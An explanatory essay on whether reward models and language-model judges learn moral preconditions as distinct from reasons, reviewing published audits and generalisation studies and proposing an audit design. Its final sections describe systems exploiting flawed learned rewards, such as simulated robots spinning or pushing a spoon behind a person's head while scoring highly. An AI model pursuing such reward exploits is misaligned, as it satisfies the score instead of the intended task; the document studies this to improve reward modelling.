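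People's specific requests were more informative about the weight they gave to length than their abstract priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities added no detectable information about this weight. By analogy, a judge's answer to the specific question of whether the friend's rent would matter if the man were broke should be more informative than her general opinion of generosity.

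The reasons people gave for particular choices closely matched their own ratings of the chosen answer (people who found an answer helpful said they chose it for being helpful) but were only weakly related to measurable features of the text. Participants gave both the reasons and the ratings after the conversation, which may have made them more alike. In the rent example, advice to give money is helpful only if the friend needs it and the man can spare it. "I chose it because it was helpful" therefore covers both facts and adds nothing to what the choice showed about the role of each. Methods that collect reasons from judges need more specific ones.

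The scores also contained interactions. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length rose by 1.68 points, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers shrank by 1.18 points. A controversial topic therefore behaves like a modifier. A reward model could learn this from the scores because many participants shared the pattern.

Learning one person's conditions would be much harder. The typical participant had only six conversations, and weights estimated from half of a participant's conversations barely correlated with weights from the other half. A model without personal information ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. The most helpful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11.

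Developers therefore usually have to combine many people's judgements, which can hide the conditions that individual judges apply. Suppose half the judges in the kidney example give a patient 2 points for having dependents only if the dependents are young, and the other half give 2 points whatever the dependents' age. The average is then 2 points for young dependents and 1 point for older ones. A model fitted to the combined judgements would treat youth as a modifier that doubles the weight of dependents, although it is a precondition for half the judges and irrelevant to the rest.

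## What audits of reward models and language-model judges find

Even if judges apply a precondition consistently, a reward model trained on their choices may not learn it. To check, researchers can change one feature of an answer and see how the trained model's score changes, change the context and see whether the model's preference changes accordingly, or look inside the model for the features that determine its scores. They designed most of these audits to find other faults, such as a bias toward long answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preconditions.

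### Changing one feature of an answer

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours cheerful answers is to compare its average score for cheerful answers with its average score for gloomy ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, explain why this can mislead. If the gloomy answers in the dataset also contain more typos, the comparison mixes up the effects of gloom and typos. They would rather compare each answer with a version of itself that differs only in tone. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and y(1) and y(0) are the cheerful and gloomy versions, the quantity they want is

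average effect = mean of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))].

A language model can rewrite a text to change one attribute, but it tends to change other things as well. In one test, researchers measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One review started with "It", was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o, asked to rewrite it to start with a consonant, also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

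RATE solves this problem by rewriting the review a second time, so that it starts with "It" again. Like the first rewrite, this version has no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because both contain the corrections.

The researchers then added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite method attributed a growing effect to the vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. When they tested several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. One model, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to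 penalise complexity.

RATE is good at separating real effects from spurious ones, but it reports average effects, which can make a precondition look like a reason. The researchers also compute separate averages for answers that originally had the feature and answers that didn't, and the two can differ substantially. Suppose that recommending a gift adds 2 points when the friend needs money and the man can spare it, and 0 otherwise. If both facts hold for 90% of the answers that originally recommended a gift and for 20% of the others, the two averages are 1.8 and 0.4. An auditor who saw this difference would know that the effect depends on something else, but wouldn't know what it was.

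The proof that rewriting errors cancel out assumes that they don't interact with other influences on the score. Suppose the rewriting model always adds "make sure your own rent is covered" to financial advice. Both rewritten versions then contain this reminder, so the audit measures how the reward model scores advice to give with the reminder attached. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to the same advice without the reminder, the audit could miss it.

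Finally, RATE changes the answer, whereas the facts in the rent example are in the prompt. An auditor could rewrite the prompt instead, but adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its choices, so she shouldn't compare one answer's scores under the two prompts. She should compare the gap between the scores of two answers, such as advice to give and advice not to. She could measure how the man's finances affect this gap, separately for friends who are in need and friends who aren't. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the researchers spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

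### Preferences that should reverse

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether models' preferences change with the context. They start from Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which aren't. They think many, perhaps most, of the comparisons people make for reward models are non-basic. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

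GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 samples, in pairs. Both samples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two answers, but their contexts favour opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favours the answer with nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the answer about pineapple's effect on the food industry. The context is either a short criterion that states what matters or a longer scenario that implies it. A model that ignores the context can get only half of the samples right.

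| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 52% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, a reward model | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B as judge | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after further training | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 samples | – | 97% | 95% |

These models are now old, but the results show that ordinary reward models could already use context. They did worse when they had to work out what the context implied. The further training included samples of the same kind, so the high scores in that row don't measure how well the model would handle other kinds of context.

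A missing precondition cancels a reason rather than reversing it. If the man has no money to spare, his friend's need stops counting in favour of a gift, but it doesn't start to count against one. To test for this difference, we need cases in which the right response is to have no preference.

Pitis and colleagues came close with an experiment on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They added one of two instructions to the prompts: either that this was a game of nonsense and the ratings should be random, or that the aim was to collect bad examples, so poor answers should get higher ratings. The quality of an answer should stop counting in its favour in the game of nonsense, which makes it like the games in which there may be no reason against lying, and should count against it in the search for bad examples. The table gives the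 percentage of comparisons in which each model still preferred the answer that people had preferred.

| Model | No instruction | Game of nonsense (ideally 50%) | Bad examples (ideally low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |
| Mistral RM after further training | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |

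UltraRM hardly responded to either instruction, while GPT-4 Turbo distinguished them well. The model with further training was roughly indifferent in the game of nonsense, as it should have been, but also when it should have preferred the worse answer. Results varied between datasets. On another dataset, Llama 3 Instruct 70B chose the better answer in only 29% of the nonsense cases, as if the instruction had reversed its preferences. This is understandable, since the instruction also said that the response should be nonsensical.

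Even a model that prefers the better answer exactly 50% of the time may still be responding to quality. The percentage measures only how often the better answer won, so large preferences in both directions could cancel out. To find out whether the model is indifferent, an auditor should look at the size of the gaps between its scores.

### When the prompt leaves the condition out

In these tests, the prompt contains the relevant context. Real users often leave it out, and Pitis and colleagues give a formula for the errors that can result. Let Δ be the correct gap between the scores of two answers, and let a hat mark the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model assumes that it is ĉ, then

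|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context. The second is the additional error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose the man asks whether to help his friend but doesn't mention that he is broke. Suppose also that the correct gap in favour of advising a gift is 0. The model would put the gap at 0.5 if he had mentioned this, but instead it judges the case as if he had money and puts the gap at 2. Of the total error of 2 points, 0.5 comes from misjudging the case and 1.5 from the false assumption.

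An audit that states every fact in the prompt measures only the 0.5. A model that has learned the precondition could pass the audit and still give this man bad advice because it assumes the precondition holds. Developers might fix this by training the model to prefer answers that ask about his finances.

### Style as a reason

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on a harder version of the same problem. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, in styles that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote four prompts for each task, each making a different answer the most suitable. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The test also included two paraphrases of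 every prompt.

| Model | Better of two answers (chance: 50%) | Best of four answers (chance: 25%) | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked for a ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for a ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The Skywork model, which outputs a score, was the best at choosing between two answers. Qwen3-235B was marginally better at finding the best of four, but both models chose the wrong answer in about half of the four-answer tasks. These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because Pitis and colleagues deliberately made their samples easy to judge given the context.

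The conditions in this benchmark concern style rather than morality, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The benchmark is still relevant because whether a feature is spurious can depend on the context, as holists say about reasons, and researchers who try to make reward models robust often treat style as spurious. For example, an informal tone counts in favour of an explanation for teenagers and against a legal definition, so a model that had learned to ignore tone everywhere would do badly on both prompts.

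Even the Skywork model changed its ranking of the four answers in 42% of cases when only the wording changed. So if an auditor tests a precondition by adding "he has no money to spare" to a prompt and the ranking changes, she can't conclude from that alone that the model responded to the man's finances. A choice between two answers is probably more stable than a full ranking of four, but she would still need several wordings of each fact to tell its effect from noise.

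### Reading a model's features

Some researchers have tried to build reward models whose scores people can trace to particular features. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often see what the texts that activate a feature have in common.

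Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use 16 times as many features as there are numbers in the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, this makes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. They took a Llama 3 model, put the autoencoder halfway up and removed the layers above it. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(x,y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ,

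where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. They then trained the weights and the layers below the autoencoder on ordinary comparisons between answers.

GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature it described as about ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, had a positive weight, while one about harmful or illegal advice had a negative weight. The researchers could also adjust the model by hand. When they multiplied the weight of a feature associated with safety, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. Making the model easier to interpret didn't make it less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

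The features' descriptions are less reliable than their weights. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which has little to do with ethics. An auditor looking for a feature with a more specific meaning, such as "recommends help that the user can afford", would have to read the texts herself.

### Whether a weighted sum can express a precondition

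As the rent example showed, a sum of fixed weights on separate facts can't express a precondition. A weighted sum of the autoencoder's features can, but only if the layers below have already combined the relevant facts into one feature. For example, a single feature might stand for "recommends a gift that meets a need and that the giver can afford". With a weight of 4, this feature alone gives the right scores in the rent example.

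Other weights could also produce the same scores. The model could instead give +4 to "recommends a gift to someone in need" and −4 to "recommends a gift to someone in need from a giver who can't afford it". An auditor who read the first model's weights would find an atomist's complete reason. In the second model's weights, she would find a reason to give and an equally strong reason against giving. She wouldn't find a precondition in either model, although both handle it correctly.

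The sum includes only the 192 strongest active features in a text, so extra material in an answer could push out a feature that would otherwise have raised its score. To an auditor this would look like a disabler, though it would have nothing to do with morality.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can combine features itself. The method uses a trained autoencoder to choose 256 directions in the language model's activations, measures how far each text's activations point in each direction, and feeds these measurements to the network. It trains less than 1% as many parameters as ordinary reward models and reached 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets about safety and truthfulness.

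However, the way the researchers choose the directions could discard preconditions. They calculate how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers, including the prompt in both, and keep the 128 features with the largest difference each way. Suppose the friend needs money in every prompt, and the man can spare it in half of them. For each prompt, one answer recommends a gift and the other doesn't, and judges prefer the one that does exactly when the man can spare the money.

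| Feature | Active in preferred answers | Active in rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man has money to spare | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The answer recommends a gift | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The answer recommends a gift he can afford | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| The answer recommends a gift he can't afford | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The method would discard the two simple features and keep the two combinations, if the autoencoder contains them. If the combinations are missing, the small network may lack the information it needs to work out the precondition, although some of it could survive in other directions. The problem comes from judging features one at a time, as in an audit that relies on average effects.

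You couldn't tell this from the finished model's accuracy, which fell by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points when random directions replaced the selected ones. Much of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the features the researchers selected as relevant to people's preferences, and a list of those features only partly explains why one answer scored higher than another.

### Language models as moral judges

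Developers often use language models in place of human judges, and a reward model trained on the language models' choices may inherit their mistakes about preconditions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures how 22 language models respond to changes in a moral dilemma. In each dilemma, the model must choose between following and breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

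The researchers started with 302 dilemmas and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each:

- One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life.
- One adds vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams.
- One replaces strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages become "your family".

The researchers asked each model about each version 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. They measured the shift as the probability that the model would break the rule in the variation minus the probability in the original. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on average.

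The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who responded more strongly to family ties (12.2 points) and suffering (10.5 points) than to the benefits (8.3 points). A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the variations as they did. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and an older model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, on only 35%. Yet the older model's responses to suffering correlated more closely with people's across dilemmas (0.61 compared with 0.50). These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few dilemmas, but they suggest that testing a judge on ordinary cases is a poor way to find out which considerations change its verdicts.

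The method for comparing models with people comes partly from *MoCa* (2023), in which Nie and colleagues tested language models on stories from experiments about causal and moral judgement. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighted factors such as whether somebody had broken a norm differently from people. Like the later study, *MoCa* measures how much factors matter but doesn't separate reasons from preconditions.

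None of the three variations is clearly a precondition. The fact that the hostages are the person's family could be a separate reason to save them, or it could strengthen the reason their lives already provide, as in Tucker's example of the man who can save his wife. The screams might only draw attention to suffering that a reader could have inferred. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model ought to be to details like these. They also acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift could come from rewording the dilemma.

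In a further experiment, they changed how strongly a Llama model responded to context by altering its activations. They subtracted the activations for each original dilemma from those for its variation and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the variation had affected the model's choice. Adding a multiple of this average to the model's activations strengthened its response to context, and subtracting one weakened it. To test a precondition, researchers could find the average difference that "he has money to spare" makes to the activations, then add it in cases where the friend needs nothing. If the model then favored a gift more strongly, it would be treating the spare money as a reason rather than a precondition.

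### Details that should not matter

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite ability, ignoring what is irrelevant. They had eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant material, such as an emotional story, an old chat or unnecessary details, and checked whether the lists stayed the same.

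Some of the added details "might be morally relevant under other circumstances". This is the closest any of these audits comes to isolating a precondition. In the rent example, the equivalent would be mentioning that the man has plenty of money when his friend needs nothing. Two experts checked 30 of the cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant in those cases.

To compare two lists, the researchers converted each feature into a vector representing its meaning, matched it to the most similar feature in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models were still describing the same case. However, the number of features they listed often changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this might reflect changes in moral content that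 their measure is too coarse to detect.

This is a serious limitation for preconditions. Suppose a model lists ten relevant features for the original case. After the addition, it lists the same ten and also "he has plenty of money", whose closest match on the original list has a similarity of 0.6. The average for the longer list is (10 × 1 + 0.6)/11, or about 0.96. The average for the original list is 1, because all ten of its features also appear on the longer one. The model has wrongly counted his money as relevant, but its score is higher than any model's average in the study.

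The question is also too broad. If the friend did need money, a good list of morally relevant features would include both her need and his spare money, without distinguishing the reason from the precondition. Tests of this kind are most useful for cases where the reason is absent and the precondition should make no difference. They can't show whether a model responds to the precondition when the reason is present.

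### A proposal for a direct audit

None of these audits varies a reason and its precondition in combination. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time, which they note prevented them from studying how factors interact. The following design is a proposal for a more direct test.

The auditor writes four versions of a prompt, varying whether the friend needs money and whether the man has some to spare. She pairs each version with the same two answers, one advising him to give and one advising him not to, and records the gap between their scores. Four hypothetical models illustrate what she might find.

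| How the model treats his money | Neither fact holds | Only money | Only need | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a precondition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| As a reason to give | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| As irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| As a modifier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All four models give the same result when both facts hold. The case with only money, the precondition, identifies the model that treats it as a reason, and the case with only need distinguishes the other three. The auditor can also measure the interaction by adding the first and last gaps and subtracting the middle two, which gives 2, 0, 0 and 1. The interaction alone can't distinguish all four models, because it is 0 both for the model that treats his money as a reason and for the one that ignores it.

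If a language-model judge only makes choices, there are no scores to compare, but an auditor can ask it the same question many times and estimate the probability p that it recommends giving. The corresponding score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a judge that recommends giving 88% of the time has a gap of about 2.

These four cases still don't show which fact the model treats as the reason. To find out, the auditor should repeat the test with other reasons for a gift, such as a medical bill. The auditor should also test acts that don't require the man's money, such as helping with the grant application, where only her need should matter. In case the model has learned a rule only about money, the auditor should test other preconditions too, such as whether a promise was free.

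She should also include prompts that leave out one or both facts, for a total of nine prompts instead of four. These show whether the need alone raises the gap while his money alone doesn't, as Vorobej's definition of supplementation predicts. She should test preconditions that people usually meet as well as ones they rarely meet, so that she doesn't mistake a model's assumptions about what is common for a grasp of reasons.

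Scores can also help distinguish a disabled reason from an outweighed one, which verdicts often can't. Suppose a woman has to take a child to hospital and the gap in favour of going is 7 points. If she has also freely promised to be somewhere else, the gap might fall to 5, because the promise still counts for something. If she made the promise at gunpoint, the gap should stay at 7. This difference may be unreliable, however, because gaps of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9% under the Bradley–Terry rule, so ordinary training data contain very little information about which is right. Cases in which the two sides are more evenly matched would be better.

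In another test, the auditor asks why the man should give and compares the scores of the answers "because she can't pay her rent" and "because you have money to spare".

Each version needs several wordings, and some prompts should add a clearly irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the man's car, to show how much the scores move for no good reason. If a language model writes the variations, the auditor can rewrite every prompt twice, as in RATE, so that rewriting has the same side effects on all of them. The number of scenarios can be modest. If the noise in each gap is independent and has a standard deviation of about 1 point, the interaction in one scenario has a standard deviation of about 2. Averaged over 100 scenarios, its standard error is about 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish the precondition in the table from the modifier.

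The auditor also needs people's judgements on the same cases, including whether the friend's need would still be a reason if the man were broke. Without those judgements, she would learn how the model treats his money, but not whether the people it is supposed to represent would agree. Where people disagree with each other, she should compare the model with each group separately, because averaging their judgements can make a precondition look like a modifier.

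## Where generalisation to new conditions fails

The people who supply a reward model's training data mostly ask about situations they are in, so some combinations of facts rarely come up. These gaps can lead to three failures. Researchers have studied the gaps mainly in work on robots, style and wording rather than moral preconditions, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Three gaps in the data

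Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her car to her sister, who has a job interview. The interview is a reason to lend it, but only if the sister can drive. People seldom ask about lending a car to someone who can't drive, so this precondition may hold in every training case. If it does, a model that always counts an interview in favour of lending fits the data as well as one that also checks whether the sister can drive. When a user mentions that her sister has never had a driving lesson, the first model still recommends lending the car, although the interview is now only a reason to help in some other way, such as driving her there.

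A precondition can also appear with its reason so often that the model rewards the precondition alone. For example, people tend to mention their spare room when somebody needs a bed. A model trained on their questions may learn to favour an invitation whenever the prompt mentions a spare room. It may then advise a man to put up a cousin who lives across the street and doesn't need a bed.

Training does little to prevent this. Suppose the cousin needs a bed in 99% of the cases that mention a spare room. In those cases the correct preference for inviting her is 2 points, so judges favour it 88% of the time. In the other 1% the correct preference is 0 and the judges split evenly. A model that responds only to the spare room predicts 88% throughout. Its average loss is 0.373, compared with 0.369 for the correct model. Its accuracy on new cases of the same kind is identical, because no model can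 beat 50% where judges split evenly. The model may then use whichever fact is easier to learn. "Spare room" is a fixed phrase, whereas the need for a bed could arise from a cancelled flight, a divorce or a burst pipe.

The last failure involves disablers. A friend's love of a novelist is a reason to give her his new book, unless she already has a copy. If no recipient in the training data already had the gift, the model has had no chance to learn that this matters, and it may recommend a second copy.

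For McKeever and Ridge, a disabler is just the negation of a precondition, but a text-based model may treat the two differently. Many prompts about cars might say that the sister drives, so the model has at least seen the phrase. Prompts about presents hardly ever say "she doesn't have it yet", so the disabler, "she already has it", uses wording that the model has never scored.

### Confounding and latent overlap

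Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain such gaps using ideas from causal inference. They treat a prompt and its two answers like the treatment in a drug trial, and the judge's choice like the outcome. Nobody can show every possible text to every judge, so a reward model has to summarise texts by features, such as topic or truthfulness, and assume that texts with the same features get the same verdicts. This works only if every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. They call this latent positivity, or latent overlap when it has to hold within each group of users.

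Their account allows for preconditions. They argue that features of the prompt rarely just add to the reward, and usually change what the answer's features contribute to it. For example, the ideal length is different for a summary and a piece of creative writing.

They also require that people who judge one kind of text don't differ systematically from people who judge another. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both which prompts people write and which answers they prefer. One could call the reader's ability to understand jargon a precondition for the jargon to be a merit. If every niche question in the data came from an expert, that precondition always held, and the model may favour the same jargon when a worried patient asks.

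To measure the effect of poor overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, varying how strongly an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in instruction-following.

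| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one of the two qualities, are somewhat harder even for a model trained on data where the qualities are uncorrelated, but the gap doubles as the correlation rises to 0.9. A model can learn how much each quality weighs against the other only from conflicting pairs, and these become rarer as the correlation rises. If one response's advantages over the other on the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at no correlation and 14% at 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the concern is realistic.

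Both qualities are reasons here and their effects add up, so the result is only indirect evidence about preconditions. A precondition probably makes generalisation harder. A sum of two true-or-false features has three numbers to fit, so a model can learn it from three of the four combinations, but it needs all four to learn an interaction.

Their second experiment, on confounding, comes closer. In a well-known dataset, some judges rated answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two groups judged different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version with artificial labels for the missing combinations, which let them vary how often the judge's objective matched the kind of prompt. They gave the models the objective, but not the kind of prompt, and compared three designs. The basic design takes the objective as an extra input, and another has a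 separate output network for each objective. The third, which they call adversarial, also penalises hidden features that would let a second network guess the objective. The table shows accuracy on test cases where the objective and the kind of prompt didn't match.

| Matching cases in training | Basic | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
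| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training case matched, accuracy on new matching cases was between 64% and 68%, and none of the designs improved accuracy on mismatched cases. When one training case in ten was mismatched, the adversarial design recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost. The judge's objective resembles a precondition because it determines which qualities of an answer count. One risk of the adversarial design is that it discourages the model from keeping information about the kind of prompt, and whether a request is dangerous can decide whether a helpful answer is a good one.

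### Causal confusion in robots

Robotics researchers had earlier called this problem "causal confusion", which means relying on spurious features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in rewards learned from comparisons, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated tasks, they used a reward they had written to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

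| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards scored poor behaviours like this above those of the robots trained on the true reward, so the fault was not in how the robots were trained.

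The feeding task closely resembles the car case. Moving the spoon towards the back of the head is good only while the spoon is still in front of the mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. It kept rewarding movement in the same direction after the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot tried to bring the spoon behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, but one can equally describe it as a precondition that almost always held in training.

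The paper points out that a feature may matter in one context and not in another, but most of its experiments concern features that never matter. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved results on the reaching task. A developer can't remove preconditions in the same way, because the model needs them.

A correct reward during training doesn't guarantee success in new conditions either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which agents received the true reward throughout but could still confuse getting the coin with running to the right, because the coin was always on the right.

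Disablers are a particular problem in robotics because researchers usually filter failures out of their datasets. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots, and compared their rankings with those of human evaluators. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate spilled some outside the plate, but two of the models kept raising their scores as it poured. In another, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores.

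The spilled nuts are fairly close to an unseen disabler, because tipping the cup stops being progress once the nuts miss the plate. The collision is more like a separate reason against what the robot did. Tian and colleagues weren't trying to distinguish the two, and a model that has seen mostly successes could miss either.

### New wording and learned biases

Even a model that has met a precondition in training has to recognise it in different words. A user might write that her sister "has no licence" or "keeps failing her test". Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared how two kinds of reward model cope with rewording. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a small final layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward model is a language model that developers train directly on comparisons, and its score is

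r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is that probability before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely.

In a simple test, explicit and implicit models both learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing, and both were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the implicit models' preferences between paraphrases in the wrong direction.

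The explanation lies in how one training step affects other answers. If only the final layer changes, the step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)),

where h is the internal state at the end of the text. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar states, so their scores move together. In an implicit model, the change also depends on the particular words. Making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely in the same place.

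The difference was smaller but still clear when Razin and colleagues trained six language models on larger datasets.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97% | 97% |
| Maths | Other maths problems | 99% | 52% |
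| Maths | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, so neither kind always generalises better. Razin and colleagues also reject the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a round trip through a network, implicit models recognised correct solutions 99% of the time without ever producing one.

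These tests reworded or translated the answers rather than changing the facts in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about preconditions. But the formula for explicit models shows how the failure with the car could arise. A network might have one feature for "recommends lending to someone in need" and another for "recommends lending that would meet the need", which always occur together in training. If the features are equally strong and their weights start at zero, training raises both weights equally, and a preference of 2 points is split into 1 point for each. When the sister can't drive, only the first feature is active. The model then treats the precondition as a modifier, reducing its preference for lending the car to 1 point instead of removing it. It predicts that judges will favour lending 73% of the time, when the right figure is 50%. Real training also changes the features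 themselves, which could make the error larger or smaller.

Another approach is to remove known biases. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a small classifier that tries to tell from the reward model's internal states which answer has some unwanted feature, such as being longer. They train the reward model to predict judges' choices while making the classifier's task harder. Their results for three biases were:

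- **Length:** The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.53 to 0.47. The standard model had favoured length although the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average.
- **Flattery:** They added "Yes, you are right" to 40% of the training answers, more often to the preferred ones. When they later added it to the worse answers in a test, the standard model chose correctly 83% of the time and theirs 89%.
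- **Bold type:** A model trained on some deliberately misleading examples favoured bold text 89% of the time. With their method this fell to 51%.

All three are spurious features. The method requires developers to name the feature, and it weakens the feature's influence everywhere, even when the prompt makes a particular style desirable, as in the RMGAP benchmark.

### Training against a flawed reward model

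A reward model's rare mistakes matter more once developers train a language model or a robot to get high scores. Test data contain answers that systems ordinarily give, whereas optimisation searches for whatever scores best. Suppose 1% of a robot's possible plans exploit an error and score higher than any good plan. They would barely affect the results of a test on random plans. But if the robot generates 100 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, the chance that it picks a bad plan is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tian and colleagues describe systems that choose actions in this way. The robots in the study by Tien and colleagues learned their odd behaviours through training instead, and some reward models in that study led to poor behaviour despite more than 99% accuracy on test comparisons.

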